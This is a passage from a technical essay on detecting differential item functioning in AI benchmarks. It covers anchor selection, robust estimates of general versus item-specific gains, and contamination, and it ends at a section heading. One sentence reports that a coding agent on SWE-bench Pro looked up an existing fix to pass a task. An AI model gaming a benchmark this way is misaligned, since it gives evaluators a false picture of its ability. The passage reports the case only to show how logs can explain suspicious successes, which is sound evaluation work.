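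ETS uses a second measure, standardization, to describe DIF rather than to detect it. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) presents this measure alongside the odds ratio. Standardization averages the differences in pass rates across the bands, weighting each band by its number of focal-group members. In the example, the differences are 20, 20 and 10 points, so the average is about 17 points.

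A gap of 17 points on a single item looks important, but we also need to know how easily chance could produce it. If the item had no DIF, the passes in each band should split evenly between the two equal groups. We would expect 3, 6 and 8.5 older models to pass, 17.5 in all, while only 15 did. The Mantel-Haenszel test subtracts a continuity correction of 0.5 from this difference, squares the result and divides by the variance of the count, which is about 3.04:

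χ² = (|15 − 17.5| − 0.5)² / 3.04 ≈ 1.3.

Significance at the usual 5% level requires a value above 3.84. With no DIF, chance would produce a discrepancy at least this large about one time in four. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.12 to 1.36, so the data are compatible with anything from a large advantage for the newer models to a modest disadvantage.

Sixty models are too few to confirm a large effect on this item. With the same pass rates and 20 models from each group in each band, χ² would be 3.4, still short of significance. With 30 from each group per band, or 180 models in all, it would reach 5.6. *DIF detection*, a short note on research by Schulz and colleagues, describes the same problem with human test takers. The Mantel-Haenszel test detected DIF between men and women in groups of 1,000, but no longer did when the researchers randomly cut the groups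 to 100.

The ETS categories take account of this uncertainty by combining the estimated size of the DIF with the result of a statistical test (Paek and Holland, 2025). *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!*, another short technical note, gives the rules in logits. Category C ("moderate to large") requires an estimate of at least 0.64 logits that is significantly above 0.43. Category B ("slight to moderate") requires an estimate of at least 0.43 logits that is significantly different from zero. Everything else is category A ("negligible"). The invented item has an estimate of 0.89 logits with a standard error of about 0.6, so it falls in category A. That label would be misleading, because the analysis has too few models to tell a negligible shift from a very large one.

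### Correcting for many tests

A DIF analysis tests each item separately. At the 5% significance level, it would falsely flag about 600 items in a benchmark the size of MMLU-Pro (12,257 items), even if no item had DIF.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, *m*, which limits the chance of even one false flag to 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure aims to keep the expected share of false flags among all flags below a chosen level, such as 5%. It ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/*m*. It then flags the item with that p-value and every item ranked before it. *aiDIF*, a software package for checking whether AI scoring of tests treats groups differently, offers this adjustment.

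The choice of correction for multiple testing greatly changes how many items are flagged in Briggs's mathematics test. Eight of its 31 items have uncorrected p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce one or two. Based on the published p-values, four of the eight remain significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and two under the Bonferroni correction.

On a large benchmark, a strict correction for multiple testing increases the number of models needed to flag an item. Suppose the invented item above belonged to MMLU-Pro and the analyst had ten times as many models, 600, with the same pass rates. The test statistic would be about 20.7, below the Bonferroni threshold of about 21.2 for 12,257 items, so the item would still go unflagged. Analysts can reduce the number of tests by examining only items they had reason to suspect beforehand, or by testing groups of items together.

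Zeinfeld and colleagues added two other safeguards. They flagged an item only if its DIF was large enough as well as statistically significant. They also ran the whole analysis on 50 placebo datasets, in which randomly sampled students replaced the chatbots. Any flag in a placebo dataset had to be false, so the researchers could see how often the procedure wrongly flagged each item. An evaluator comparing model families could do the same by splitting one family at random, if the family is large enough.

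### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

In the two-parameter IRT model, Wallin and Huang write the focal group's advantage on an item, in logits, as

Δ(θ) = δ + γθ.

If γ is zero, the advantage is the same at every ability and the DIF is uniform. Otherwise the advantage changes with ability and the DIF is non-uniform.

Memorization would probably cause non-uniform DIF. For example, a group of models might have memorized the answer to the earlier item, with discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 0.5, so well that they pass it 95% of the time whatever their ability.

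| Ability θ | Pass rate without memorization | Pass rate with memorization | Advantage in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 95% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 68% | 95% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 90% | 95% | 0.7 |

Here δ is 3.7 and γ is −1.5. Weaker models gain the most because stronger ones could usually solve the item anyway. An analysis limited to strong models might miss the leak.

Some textbook accounts, including Briggs's, define non-uniform DIF as DIF in which the two groups' curves cross, so the item favours one group at low ability and the other at high ability. Wallin and Huang note that the curves need not cross within the relevant range of ability. In the example, the curves cross only at θ = 2.5, where even a model that had not seen the item would pass 95% of the time.

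The Mantel-Haenszel method can miss differential item functioning when the two groups' curves cross, because it combines all the bands into one odds ratio. Suppose an item has difficulty 0 for both groups, but discrimination 1.5 for the reference group and 0.6 for the focal group. At θ = −1, the reference group passes 18% of the time and the focal group 35%. At θ = +1, the rates are 82% and 65%. If the models are spread evenly around zero, the two differences cancel and the common odds ratio is close to 1.

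### Logistic regression

Logistic regression can detect both kinds of DIF and doesn't require the analyst to divide the scores into bands. For each item, with R for a model's rest score and G equal to 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group, the full equation is

logit P(pass) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G).

The analyst fits the equation three times. The first version contains only the score, the second adds the group term β₂G, and the third adds the interaction β₃(R × G). If the second fits significantly better than the first, the item has uniform DIF. If the third fits significantly better than the second, the DIF is non-uniform. In Briggs's mathematics test, the item with the largest DIF had pass rates of 28% for male students and 16% for female students. Adding the group term improved the fit by 18.5 on the chi-squared scale, far more than chance would explain, but adding the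 interaction improved it by only 0.002. The male advantage on that item was therefore about the same at every score level.

When the interaction is present, β₂ alone is hard to interpret because it gives the difference between the groups at a rest score of zero, where there may be no models. Zeinfeld and colleagues instead report the difference at the median score.

The equation also gives an estimate of DIF when the groups' scores barely overlap, which is convenient but somewhat risky. If most of the older models score below 50% and most of the newer ones above it, the estimate relies on extending each group's curve to scores where that group has few models, so it depends on the logistic curve having the right shape.

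### Comparing item parameters between groups

An IRT analysis estimates ability and the items' properties together. The analyst lets the studied item have a different discrimination and difficulty in each group and checks whether this fits the responses better than shared values do. A likelihood-ratio test compares the fit of the two versions. A Wald test divides the estimated differences by their uncertainty. If the discriminations are equal, the difference in difficulty measures uniform DIF. For the item with discrimination 1.5, an advantage of 2.2 logits equals a difficulty about 1.5 units lower for the focal group.

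Matching on an ability estimate rather than a raw score allows for differences in discrimination between items, but it requires a stronger assumption about the shape of the item curves. *Investigating item complexity as a source of cross-national DIF in TIMSS math and science* (Huang, Bolt and Lyu, 2024) examines what happens when that assumption is wrong, using TIMSS, an international school assessment in which pupils' average ability varies widely between countries. Some of the apparent DIF shrank substantially when the researchers let the curves of individual items be asymmetric.

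An item that requires two steps shows how such artificial DIF arises. Suppose a model must complete both steps to pass, and completes each independently with probability σ(θ), so that P(pass) = σ(θ)². This curve is the same for every model, so there is no DIF. In logits, however, its slope is 2/(1 + σ(θ)), which is about 1.8 at θ = −2 and 1.1 at θ = +2. An analyst who fits the standard curve separately to weak and strong models will find two different discriminations, and may report non-uniform DIF that doesn't exist. This error is a danger in AI evaluation because agent tasks often require many steps in a row and the generations being compared can be far apart in ability. The Mantel-Haenszel method doesn't avoid it, because asymmetric curves can produce false flags there too.

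### Why the comparison needs anchors

All these methods match the groups on an ability that the analyst estimates from the items. In the Rasch model, the chance of a pass depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − b. Adding the same constant to the ability of every newer model and to the difficulty of every item for those models leaves these differences, and so the predicted responses, unchanged. The predicted responses are therefore the same whether the newer models have improved by one logit or every item has become one logit easier for them. No statistical test can distinguish these two cases from the responses alone, however many models take the benchmark.

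To compare the groups, the analyst has to fix the scale by assumption, usually by choosing anchor items that are assumed to work identically in both groups. In principle, the Rasch model needs only one anchor. In an example from Wallin and Huang, three of five items work the same way in both groups, and the fourth and fifth are 0.6 and 0.8 logits easier for the focal group. If we suppose that the focal group consists of newer models whose ability has truly risen by 0.5, the following three descriptions fit the data equally well.

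| Assumption that fixes the scale | Shift on items 1–3 | Shift on item 4 | Shift on item 5 | Estimated gain in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1–3 are anchors | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | 0.50 |
| Item 5 is the anchor | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 1.30 |
| The shifts average zero | −0.28 | +0.32 | +0.52 | 0.78 |

A positive shift means the item is easier for the newer models. With item 5 as the anchor, the three sound items appear to have become harder, and the estimated gain is more than twice the true gain. Halpin and Gilbert warn that a bad anchor can even reverse the conclusion. If the newer models had actually been 0.5 logits worse, anchoring on item 5 would have made them look 0.3 logits better.

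The differences between items are the same in every row. Item 5 is always 0.8 logits easier for the newer models relative to items 1–3. The data can therefore show that the relative difficulty of two items changed, but not which item changed. To say that item 5 has DIF and item 1 does not, we need a reason to believe that item 1 works the same way for older and newer models.

The Mantel-Haenszel method and logistic regression rely on the same assumption, though less visibly, because they use the matching score as the anchor. Leaving the studied item out of that score removes its shift from the matching, but not the shifts of the other items.

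Separate IRT analyses of the two groups can also hide the assumption, because software commonly sets the average ability in each analysis to zero. Briggs describes two groups whose true averages are 0 and 0.5. If an analyst fits them separately, the half-unit difference in ability shows up as a difference in item difficulty, and every item looks harder for the first group. The analyst has to put the two sets of difficulties on a common scale before comparing them.

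### Choosing anchors from the data

Evaluators rarely know in advance which items are sound. A common procedure, called purification, tries to find them from the responses:

1. Estimate ability from all the items.
2. Test every item for DIF and set aside the flagged ones.
3. Estimate ability again without the influence of the flagged items.
4. Test every item against the new estimates, including those set aside earlier.
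5. Repeat until two rounds in a row flag the same items.

The *lordif* software that Briggs describes follows this pattern, but it keeps each flagged item in the analysis and gives it separate parameters for each group. That way, the item still helps to rank models within a group without affecting the comparison between groups.

Purification works well when only a few items have shifted. But it is circular, because the current anchors determine which items look shifted, and those results determine the next anchors. Wallin and Huang stress that reaching a stable set of anchors doesn't show that the items in it are sound.

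Suppose that a benchmark has 100 items of similar difficulty and that the newer models are no better than the older ones. Sixty of the items leaked into the newer models' training data, which made each of those items one logit easier for them. The first estimate of ability uses all 100 items, so the newer models appear to have gained about 0.6 logits. Relative to that gain, the leaked items look about 0.4 logits too easy and the 40 clean items 0.6 logits too hard. If the analyst flags shifts above 0.43 logits, the procedure sets aside the clean items and keeps the leaked ones. In the next round, the leaked items all show the same one-logit shift, so the same 40 items are flagged and the procedure stops. The result is a false general gain of one logit, with the 40 clean items wrongly flagged.

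Leaked items distort the results well before they become a majority. With 20 leaked items, the first estimate makes each of the 80 clean items look about 0.2 logits too hard. The size limit would still separate leaked items from clean ones, but an analyst who had many test takers and relied on significance alone would begin to flag clean items too. Halpin and Gilbert cite studies in which conventional methods could fail badly once more than about 20% of the items had shifted in the same direction.

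Contamination is likely to produce this pattern, because seeing an item during training usually makes it easier for the model. Contamination can also affect most of a benchmark, as Qin and colleagues found with GSM8K.

Other ways of choosing anchors don't remove the problem. Analysts can use a few anchors, which gives an imprecise scale, or many, which raises the risk that one of them has DIF. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) discusses methods that estimate all the shifts at once, using a penalty that pushes small ones to exactly zero. These methods avoid repeated rounds of testing but implicitly assume that many items have no DIF. The robust estimator that Halpin and Gilbert use also depends on an assumption about the pattern of shifts, though a weaker one. When analysts use the same responses to choose anchors and test items, ordinary p-values and confidence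 intervals don't account for the uncertainty in the choice of anchors.

If every item has shifted by the same amount, which can happen when all the items share an answer format, only outside evidence, such as results on new items in another format, can reveal the shift.

### Interpreting a flagged item

A flag shows that matched groups passed an item at different rates, but the cause could be contamination, a quirk of format, a second ability or a badly fitting curve. Analysts usually start looking for the cause by reading the flagged items. In the chatbot study, two chemistry experts reviewed them independently, then discussed their differences until they agreed. Wallin and Huang also describe using response times and records of test takers' actions. A coding agent's logs can serve the same purpose and may be more informative. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, Cursor found logs that showed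 the agent looking up an existing fix, which explains a surprising success much better than the response matrix could. Response times are more ambiguous, since a quick answer may come from fluency or from guessing.

Briggs calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for an item to be biased. For example, if newer models do unusually well on a coding item because they are better at reading error messages, the item has DIF, but most people would count reading error messages as part of coding. Removing the item would make the benchmark narrower. Giving it separate parameters for each group keeps it useful for comparisons within a group, but it then contributes nothing to the comparison between old and new models.

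The number of items flagged for DIF doesn't measure how much DIF has distorted a benchmark gain. Large shifts in a dozen items may cancel out if half favour each group, while small shifts in the same direction across many items can add up to several points, even if none is individually significant. To find out how much of a gain is general, the analyst has to estimate the change in ability itself.

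## Separating general gains from item-specific gains

Halpin and Gilbert devised a way to estimate that change for trials of teaching programmes. These trials tend to report larger effects when the researchers wrote the test themselves, by 0.30 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.27 in science according to two meta-analyses that Halpin and Gilbert cite. One suspected reason is that some test questions resemble material that only the treated pupils saw. Benchmark gains may be inflated in the same way when a developer trains a model with a particular benchmark in mind.

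Testing each item for DIF is poorly suited to this problem, because DIF caused by a treatment can be detected only after the treatment, and dropping the affected items then would look like choosing the result. Halpin and Gilbert instead estimate the treatment's effect twice, once weighting all items equally and once giving outlying items less weight, and test whether the two estimates differ.

### The effect on each item

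Let X_i be the score on item *i*, and let T be 1 for the treatment group and 0 for the control group. Halpin and Gilbert start from a linear model of the average score:

E[X_i | T] = a_i E[θ | T] + b_i + c_i I(T = 1).

E[θ | T] is the group's average ability, and a_i is how strongly the item depends on ability. The intercept b_i is larger for easier items, whereas the difficulty *b* in earlier sections is smaller. I(T = 1) equals 1 for the treatment group and 0 otherwise, so c_i is an effect that the treatment has on this item alone.

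Subtracting the control group's average from the treatment group's gives the effect on item *i*:

a_i × (gain in average ability) + c_i.

If every c_i is zero, each item's gain is proportional to a_i, so items may still gain by different amounts. Suppose ability rises by 0.5. An item with a_i = 0.2 gains 10 percentage points and an item with a_i = 0.1 gains 5, and both gains are entirely general. If the second item gained 20 points instead, 15 of them would be item-specific.

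A straight line can't describe pass rates well, since they stop at 0% and 100%, so for real data Halpin and Gilbert use the two-parameter IRT model. They fit it separately in each group with average ability set to 0, which moves any difference in ability into the intercepts, so each item supplies its own estimate of the gain:

δ_i = (b_i1 − b_i0) / a_i0,

where 1 marks the treatment group and 0 the control group. Without DIF, every δ_i equals the true gain in ability, measured in standard deviations of the control group. If the δ_i differ by more than chance allows, something other than a change in ability has affected some of the items.

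### The naive estimate, the robust estimate and their difference

The naive estimate is the plain average of the δ_i. It corresponds to the usual practice of reporting the average gain over all items.

The robust estimate is a weighted average. It comes from Halpin (2022), in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*, which treats an item with DIF as an outlier among the δ_i, so that the analyst doesn't have to choose anchor items beforehand. The calculation starts from a provisional estimate δ, such as the median of the δ_i. Each item then gets a weight proportional to

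(1 − ((δ_i − δ)/k_i)²)²

if it lies within a distance k_i of δ, and a weight of zero if it lies further away. The cut-off k_i is usually 1.96 times the standard error of δ_i, so that a sound item has about a 5% chance of being thrown out. The weighted average becomes the new provisional estimate, and the calculation repeats until the estimate stops moving. It can settle on different answers from different starting points, so analysts should try several.

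The last step adapts a test by the econometrician Jerry Hausman, which compares two estimators that should agree if an assumption holds. Here the assumption is that item-specific effects have not distorted the naive estimate, which is the plain average. Halpin and Gilbert divide the difference between the naive and robust estimates by its standard error, which accounts for both estimates coming from the same responses. A significant result means that the reported gain depends on items whose gains differ from the rest.

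A non-significant result is weaker evidence. *robustDIF* (Halpin, 2026), the documentation for the method's software, works through simulated data with five items and a true gain of 0.50. The first item has DIF worth half a standard deviation, and the robust procedure correctly gives it no weight. Yet the naive estimate is 0.378 and the robust one 0.376, because the fifth item's estimate is by chance too low by about as much as the first item's is too high, and the two errors cancel in the average.

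### A benchmark of ten items

Suppose a model passes each of ten equally discriminating items 50% of the time. After an update, seven of the items become 0.3 logits easier for it, and the other three become 1.5 logits easier.

| | Seven items | Three items | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in logits | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.66 (average) |
| Old pass rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| New pass rate | 57.4% | 81.8% | 64.7% |
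| Gain in points | 7.4 | 31.8 | 14.7 |

The developer would report a gain of 14.7 points. The naive estimate is 0.66 logits, and the robust estimate is 0.3 logits if it discards the three outliers. If the extra improvement is limited to those three items, a new item set of the same difficulty should show a gain of about 7.4 points, half of what the developer would report.

The robust estimate discards the outliers only with enough data. With 100 independent models in each group, the standard error of each item's shift would be roughly 0.28 and the cut-off about 0.56. Even if the calculation started from the naive value of 0.66, the three outliers would be 0.84 away and would be excluded immediately. The difference of 0.36 between the naive and robust estimates would then be about six standard errors.

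With only ten models in each group, the standard error would be about 0.9 and the cut-off about 1.8. All three outliers would keep some weight, and the robust estimate would be near 0.5 even if every shift were measured exactly. That estimate would predict a gain of about 12 points on fresh items, much closer to the inflated figure than to the correct one.

### Why fewer than half the items may be affected

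Halpin and Gilbert prove that, as the number of test takers grows, the robust estimate approaches the most common value of δ_i among the items, whether or not the items that share it are sound. With unlimited data, the cut-offs become so narrow that only items with exactly the same δ_i count toward the same value.

In the worst case, all the affected items have shifted by the same amount, and the unaffected items are the largest group only if they make up more than half of the total. If every affected item has shifted by a different amount, two unaffected items are enough in principle, because no two affected items match.

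Beyond the limit, the robust estimate can be worse than the naive one. Suppose the ten-item example is reversed, so that seven items leaked and shifted by 1.5 logits, while the three clean ones shifted by 0.3. The observed gain is now 24.5 points. The naive estimate is 1.14 logits and the robust estimate is 1.5, which predicts a gain of 31.8 points on fresh items when the true figure is still 7.4. The two estimates again differ by 0.36 logits, but in the opposite direction, so the test can still detect that the items shifted by different amounts. The analyst can interpret the direction of the difference only with some reason to believe that most items are clean.

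Other estimators rely on different assumptions about the shifts. Wallin and Huang describe one that picks the gain that minimizes the total size of the item-specific shifts. With equally discriminating items, this is the median of the δ_i. Suppose four of ten items are clean and imply a gain of 0.3, while the other six imply 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. The median is 0.9, but the most common value is 0.3. The robust estimator would do better here, given enough data to tell the six values apart.

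Halpin and Gilbert's simulations show how demanding that requirement is. They generated responses to a 16-item test from 500 people in each group, with 500 repetitions for each proportion of affected items. In the first simulation, the treatment raised ability by 0.4 standard deviations, but the affected items showed no effect, as if unrelated to what the programme taught. The robust estimate stayed much closer to 0.4 than the naive one while fewer than half the items were affected. At exactly half, it was sometimes near 0.4 and sometimes near 0. Above half, it moved to 0.

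The second simulation is closer to contamination. The treatment did not raise ability, but pre-exposure made the affected items 0.4 to 0.5 logits easier, producing apparent gains of 0.2 to 1 standard deviation depending on the item's discrimination. Because these gains all differed, two clean items should in theory have been enough to protect the robust estimate. In practice, this protection failed once half the items were affected. The apparent gains had a standard deviation of about 0.175, while the standard errors of the individual estimates were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, so the gains on the leaked items were hard to tell apart. In both simulations, the naive and robust estimates usually still differed when most items were affected, so the test kept some power to detect a problem.

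The theory also has gaps. In *Differential Test Functioning via Robust Scaling*, Halpin (2024) calls the proof "not entirely satisfying", partly because its cut-off depends on the true distances between the item effects, which no analyst knows. The proof also requires sound items to have exactly equal effects. If every item's effect differs slightly from the others, no value is strictly the most common, and the robust estimate is better understood as the point where the item effects cluster most densely.

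### The education trials

Halpin and Gilbert applied the test to 34 datasets from 22 randomized trials in 13 countries, with 224,572 participants and 784 items. The naive and robust estimates differed significantly at the 95% level in 8 datasets, three of them from a single study. Without DIF, about two such differences would be expected by chance. At the more lenient 80% level, the estimates differed in 15 datasets, against about seven expected by chance. The method gave zero weight to at least a tenth of the items in 13 datasets and to none in 11. It discarded more items in trials that reported larger effects. Item-specific effects were common in these trials but far from universal.

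The re-analysis also reproduced the gap that had prompted it, with effects 0.30 standard deviations larger on researcher-written tests than on independent ones. After Halpin and Gilbert adjusted for how much the two estimates differed, the gap fell to 0.16 and was no longer significant at the 5% level.

This looks like strong evidence that item-specific effects explain about half of the gap, but I would not lean on it heavily.

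The naive estimate is both the reported effect and part of the discrepancy, so this overlap may produce some of the association between the two. About half of the 11 independently written tests also came from one study. Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, used a larger collection of 54 effects from 32 studies and measured the spread of the item-specific effects instead. Adjusting for that spread reduced the gap in effect size between researcher-developed and independently developed outcomes only from 0.14 to 0.12 standard deviations.

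### Old and new models in place of pupils

In AI evaluation, the old version of a model can serve as the control and the new version as the treatment. The treatment can also be a single training step, such as fine-tuning, with the model before that step as the control.

No published study appears to have applied Halpin and Gilbert's test to an AI benchmark. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, described even ordinary DIF analysis across model families as "still nascent". *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) used a similar form of analysis to compare six versions of Google's Gemini, fitting a regression with an effect for each version and random effects for items and subtests. The regression allows some items to be harder than others, but it has no term that allows some items to gain more than others, which is needed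 to separate general gains from item-specific ones.

Applying the test to AI means giving up several features of the trials, starting with random assignment. In a trial, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before the treatment, so a later difference in ability is due to the treatment. Older and newer AI models differ in size, training data and much else. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ran into this problem when they grouped models by whether each could have seen a benchmark before its training ended. In a set of 12 models, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no unexposed models. In a set of 69, the unexposed models were few, old and weak. The estimated effect of exposure on GSM8K is very weak evidence about contamination because its sign depends on the weighting. It was +1.72 logits when every item counted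 equally and −0.78 when more precisely measured items counted for more.

Comparing a model with its direct successor avoids part of this problem, because the old version shows what the model could do without the update. But an update usually changes many things at once. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compared Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with a version fine-tuned on data from a US health survey. The fine-tuned version did better on the target questions and worse on two general benchmarks, especially GSM8K. These differences reflect the fine-tuning as a whole, so the comparison can't isolate how much of the improvement came from practice with the same task formats. Developers could restore random assignment by training many small models and randomly choosing which ones receive the new data, but doing this with the largest models would be far too expensive.

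The number of test takers is a harder limit. Halpin and Gilbert left out datasets with 500 participants or fewer, whereas a model family may have only a handful of versions. Pooling several families gives more models, but they are not independent. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) adds that the same training change can have quite different effects in different families, so a pooled estimate is more precise but may not describe any of them well.

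Evaluators can instead run two versions of a model many times on every item. A hundred runs of each would measure the shift on an item about as precisely as the hundred models in the earlier example. But repeated runs show only how one model's chances of passing changed, and any peculiarity of that model recurs in every run. Two versions are also too few to estimate how sharply each item discriminates, so the analyst has to estimate the a_i from other models or assume they are equal.

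Repeated runs of real models suggest that the average score can also rise while scores on many items fall. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran two pairs of model versions ten times each on 2,000 MMLU-Pro items. The average score rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. More than half of the items had scores too close to 0% or 100% to analyse. Among the rest, 34% improved and 28% got worse between the Llama versions, and 47% improved and 39% got worse between the Qwen versions. The median size of these changes was 50 percentage points for Llama and 90 for Qwen.

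Gains like these don't look much like a shared shift with a few outliers. In the Llama comparison, the largest group of analysable items, 38%, showed no reliable change, so a robust estimate could be close to zero. That would be misleading if the update had really improved the model on a third of the material. Items at 0% or 100% are a separate problem because their logits are infinite or nearly so. Halpin and Gilbert excluded items with pass rates below 2% or above 98%, and the same rule would remove a large share of the items in many AI benchmarks.

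### Inflation that affects every item equally

Suppose all ten items in the earlier example became easier by 0.9 logits because the update taught the model something about the benchmark's answer format. The score rises by 21 points. The naive and robust estimates are both 0.9, so their difference is zero and the test detects no problem.

No refinement of the test can fix this, for the same reason that DIF analyses need anchors. If the item-specific effects are proportional to discrimination, so that c_i = a_i × h for some constant *h*, the effect on item *i* becomes

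a_i × (gain in average ability + h).

A larger gain in ability would produce the same result. New items can reveal the inflation if they don't share the feature that caused it.

Memorizing the whole test would usually produce less even gains across items. If a model learned every answer well enough to pass each item 95% of the time, the hardest items would gain the most in logits, and the items' old difficulties would no longer predict its results. The naive and robust estimates might differ, but neither would give the true gain, because no unaffected items would remain. Familiarity with a format or a grader's habits is probably more likely to shift all the items by a similar amount.

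Contamination can also affect all models equally instead of all items equally, and Xiao and Cheng's main analysis cannot detect this. They compared each model's accuracy on the original items of four benchmarks with its accuracy on paraphrases of those items. Models known to have been fine-tuned on the test items scored about 19 points higher on the original wording, after a correction for differences in difficulty. Models trained only on the benchmarks' legitimate training data showed no such advantage. Among 47 public models, the rankings on original items and on paraphrases had a correlation of 0.997.

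Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination has inflated the public models' scores by similar amounts without changing their order. They have good evidence that the order is unchanged, but their comparison doesn't establish that the scores are inflated. They measured each public model's advantage on the original wording against the median model's, so 47 equally contaminated models would produce the same result as 47 clean ones. They acknowledge that the audit is "blind to contamination that is perfectly uniform across all models".

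The controlled models also show why a paraphrase cannot fully replace a new item. Models fine-tuned on the paraphrases themselves went undetected because they had no advantage on the original wording. Testing on newly generated items did detect them, since they scored 33 points lower on those items than on the paraphrases.

### Uneven gains that reflect real learning

Halpin and Gilbert's method discounts items with unusually large gains, but a model may have made those gains by learning something. Suppose the three items with a shift of 1.5 logits are the geometry problems in a mathematics benchmark, and the update taught the model geometry. Treating the extra improvement as an artefact would then be a mistake. The gain on a new set of items would depend on how many of them were geometry problems.

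| Share of geometry in the fresh set | Gain if the model learned geometry | Gain if it memorized the three items |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 points | 7.4 points |
| 30% | 14.7 points | 7.4 points |
| 60% | 22.0 points | 7.4 points |

If the model learned geometry and the fresh set has the same mix of topics as the original, the full 14.7 points carry over. The robust estimate is then too low, and the naive average is the better guide. A later version of Halpin and Gilbert's paper, *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects Are Unduly Influenced by Item-Level Heterogeneity*, treats the effect on the construct and the effect on the test as a whole as separate quantities, either of which may be of interest.

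The objection is right about what the robust estimate leaves out, but the 14.7-point gain still holds only for tests on which three problems in ten are geometry, so it doesn't measure how much the model improved at mathematics in general. A significant difference between the naive and robust estimates shows that the reported gain depends on the mix of items, whether the cause is learning or leakage.

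Studies of both pupils and models have found that effects vary between items in ways that can be explained. *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects*, by Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues, analysed a reading programme for second-grade pupils whose benefit seemed to depend on how well the pupils had read beforehand. It seemed so because the programme had larger effects on easier items, which total scores alone could not have revealed. In Cacioli's comparison, the newer Llama model got worse at physics and the newer Qwen model at law, so some of the variation between items followed subject matter. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, found that most DIF between two developers' models disappeared once the models were matched on narrower abilities.

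The pattern of gains doesn't always show which explanation is right. In one trial that Halpin and Gilbert re-analysed, 3,689 American pupils were tested on 13 mathematics items, which fell into two fairly distinct groups, one with larger effects than the other. The naive estimate was significantly higher than the robust one. The items with larger effects may have been too close to the teaching materials, or those with smaller effects may have had little to do with what the programme taught. The two groups could also have differed in topic or difficulty.

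Explanations are easy to find after the fact, because almost any three items have something in common. Halpin and Gilbert suggest that researchers register predictions about particular items in advance. A developer who names geometry as the target of an update before running the benchmark has a better case than one who notices afterwards that the improved items involve triangles. Still, the training data may have contained the benchmark's own geometry problems. Testing the model on new geometry problems would distinguish the two explanations. Its pass rate on them should rise by about 32 points if it learned geometry and by about 7 if it memorized the old ones.

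## What has been found on capability benchmarks

Most published item-level comparisons of AI models on capability benchmarks date from 2026. Some compare successive versions of one model, which breaks a gain down into changes on individual items. Others compare one model family with another, chatbots with students, or translations of the same items. None of the studies below measured a gain and then measured it again on a new set of items, so they give only indirect evidence about whether gains carry over.

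### Two updates of small models

As Cacioli's pairs of Llama and Qwen versions showed, a small average gain can hide large movements in both directions. To decide which of the 2,000 MMLU-Pro items had changed, Cacioli adapted the reliable change index. Clinical psychologists use this index to tell whether a patient's score has changed by more than the questionnaire's measurement error. Here each item takes the place of a patient:

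index = (new pass rate − old pass rate) / S.

S is the typical error in the difference between two pass rates. Cacioli estimated it by repeatedly splitting each item's ten runs into two halves and checking how well the pass rates in the two halves agreed. An item counts as reliably changed if its index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For the Llama pair, S was 0.085, so an item's pass rate had to rise or fall by at least 0.167, which means at least two passes out of ten runs.

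This threshold looks too low for items of medium difficulty. Cacioli used one value of S for the whole benchmark, although many items have pass rates of 0% or 100%, where repeated runs don't vary. If both versions have a 50% chance of passing an item, their pass counts over ten runs each will differ by two or more about half the time by chance. Cacioli considers the single value conservative because letting S vary with difficulty flagged more items, but this calculation suggests otherwise.

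The larger changes are more reliable evidence. For Llama, about 300 of the 952 items analysed changed by at least four passes in ten. Chance would produce at most about 110 changes of that size, even if every item had a true pass rate of 50%. For Qwen, about 470 of 652 items changed that much, while chance would produce at most 75.

Those 952 and 652 items are the ones left after Cacioli excluded items that both versions always failed or both always passed. Excluding them inflates the share of items that changed. An item that the old version always failed, for example, stays in the analysis only if the new version passes it at least once. The old version always failed or always passed at least 382 of the 952 Llama items, so those items stayed in only because their pass rates changed.

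Shares of the whole benchmark are therefore a better guide. For Llama, 11.0% of all items improved and 10.3% got worse. For Qwen, 15.3% improved and 12.7% got worse. The Llama shares are still somewhat uncertain, because they amount to 426 changed items, while the breakdown of the 952 analysable items gives 591.

In a permutation check, Cacioli also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and counted the apparent changes each time. The observed count of improvements exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled counts in both pairs. The count of losses did so for Llama but not for Qwen (254, against a threshold of 299).

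We can't conclude from this check that Qwen's losses were noise. The check shuffled blocks of runs, and its thresholds are almost exactly those we would get by keeping the size of every change and flipping a coin for its direction. With Qwen's 560 changed items, for example, coin flips would produce more than 299 improvements about 5% of the time. The check therefore seems to test whether one direction is clearly more common than the other, which can't be true of both gains and losses. Llama's gains and losses apparently both passed because the observed counts add up to 591, whereas the threshold fits a total of 426.

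An item's subject was only weakly associated with whether it improved or got worse, at 0.12 for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes in the two pairs were also nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11 across the 431 items that Cacioli could analyse in both. Cacioli concludes that almost entirely different items changed in the two families. But the correlation would also be near zero if the same items had changed in both families, each time in a random direction.

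### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol

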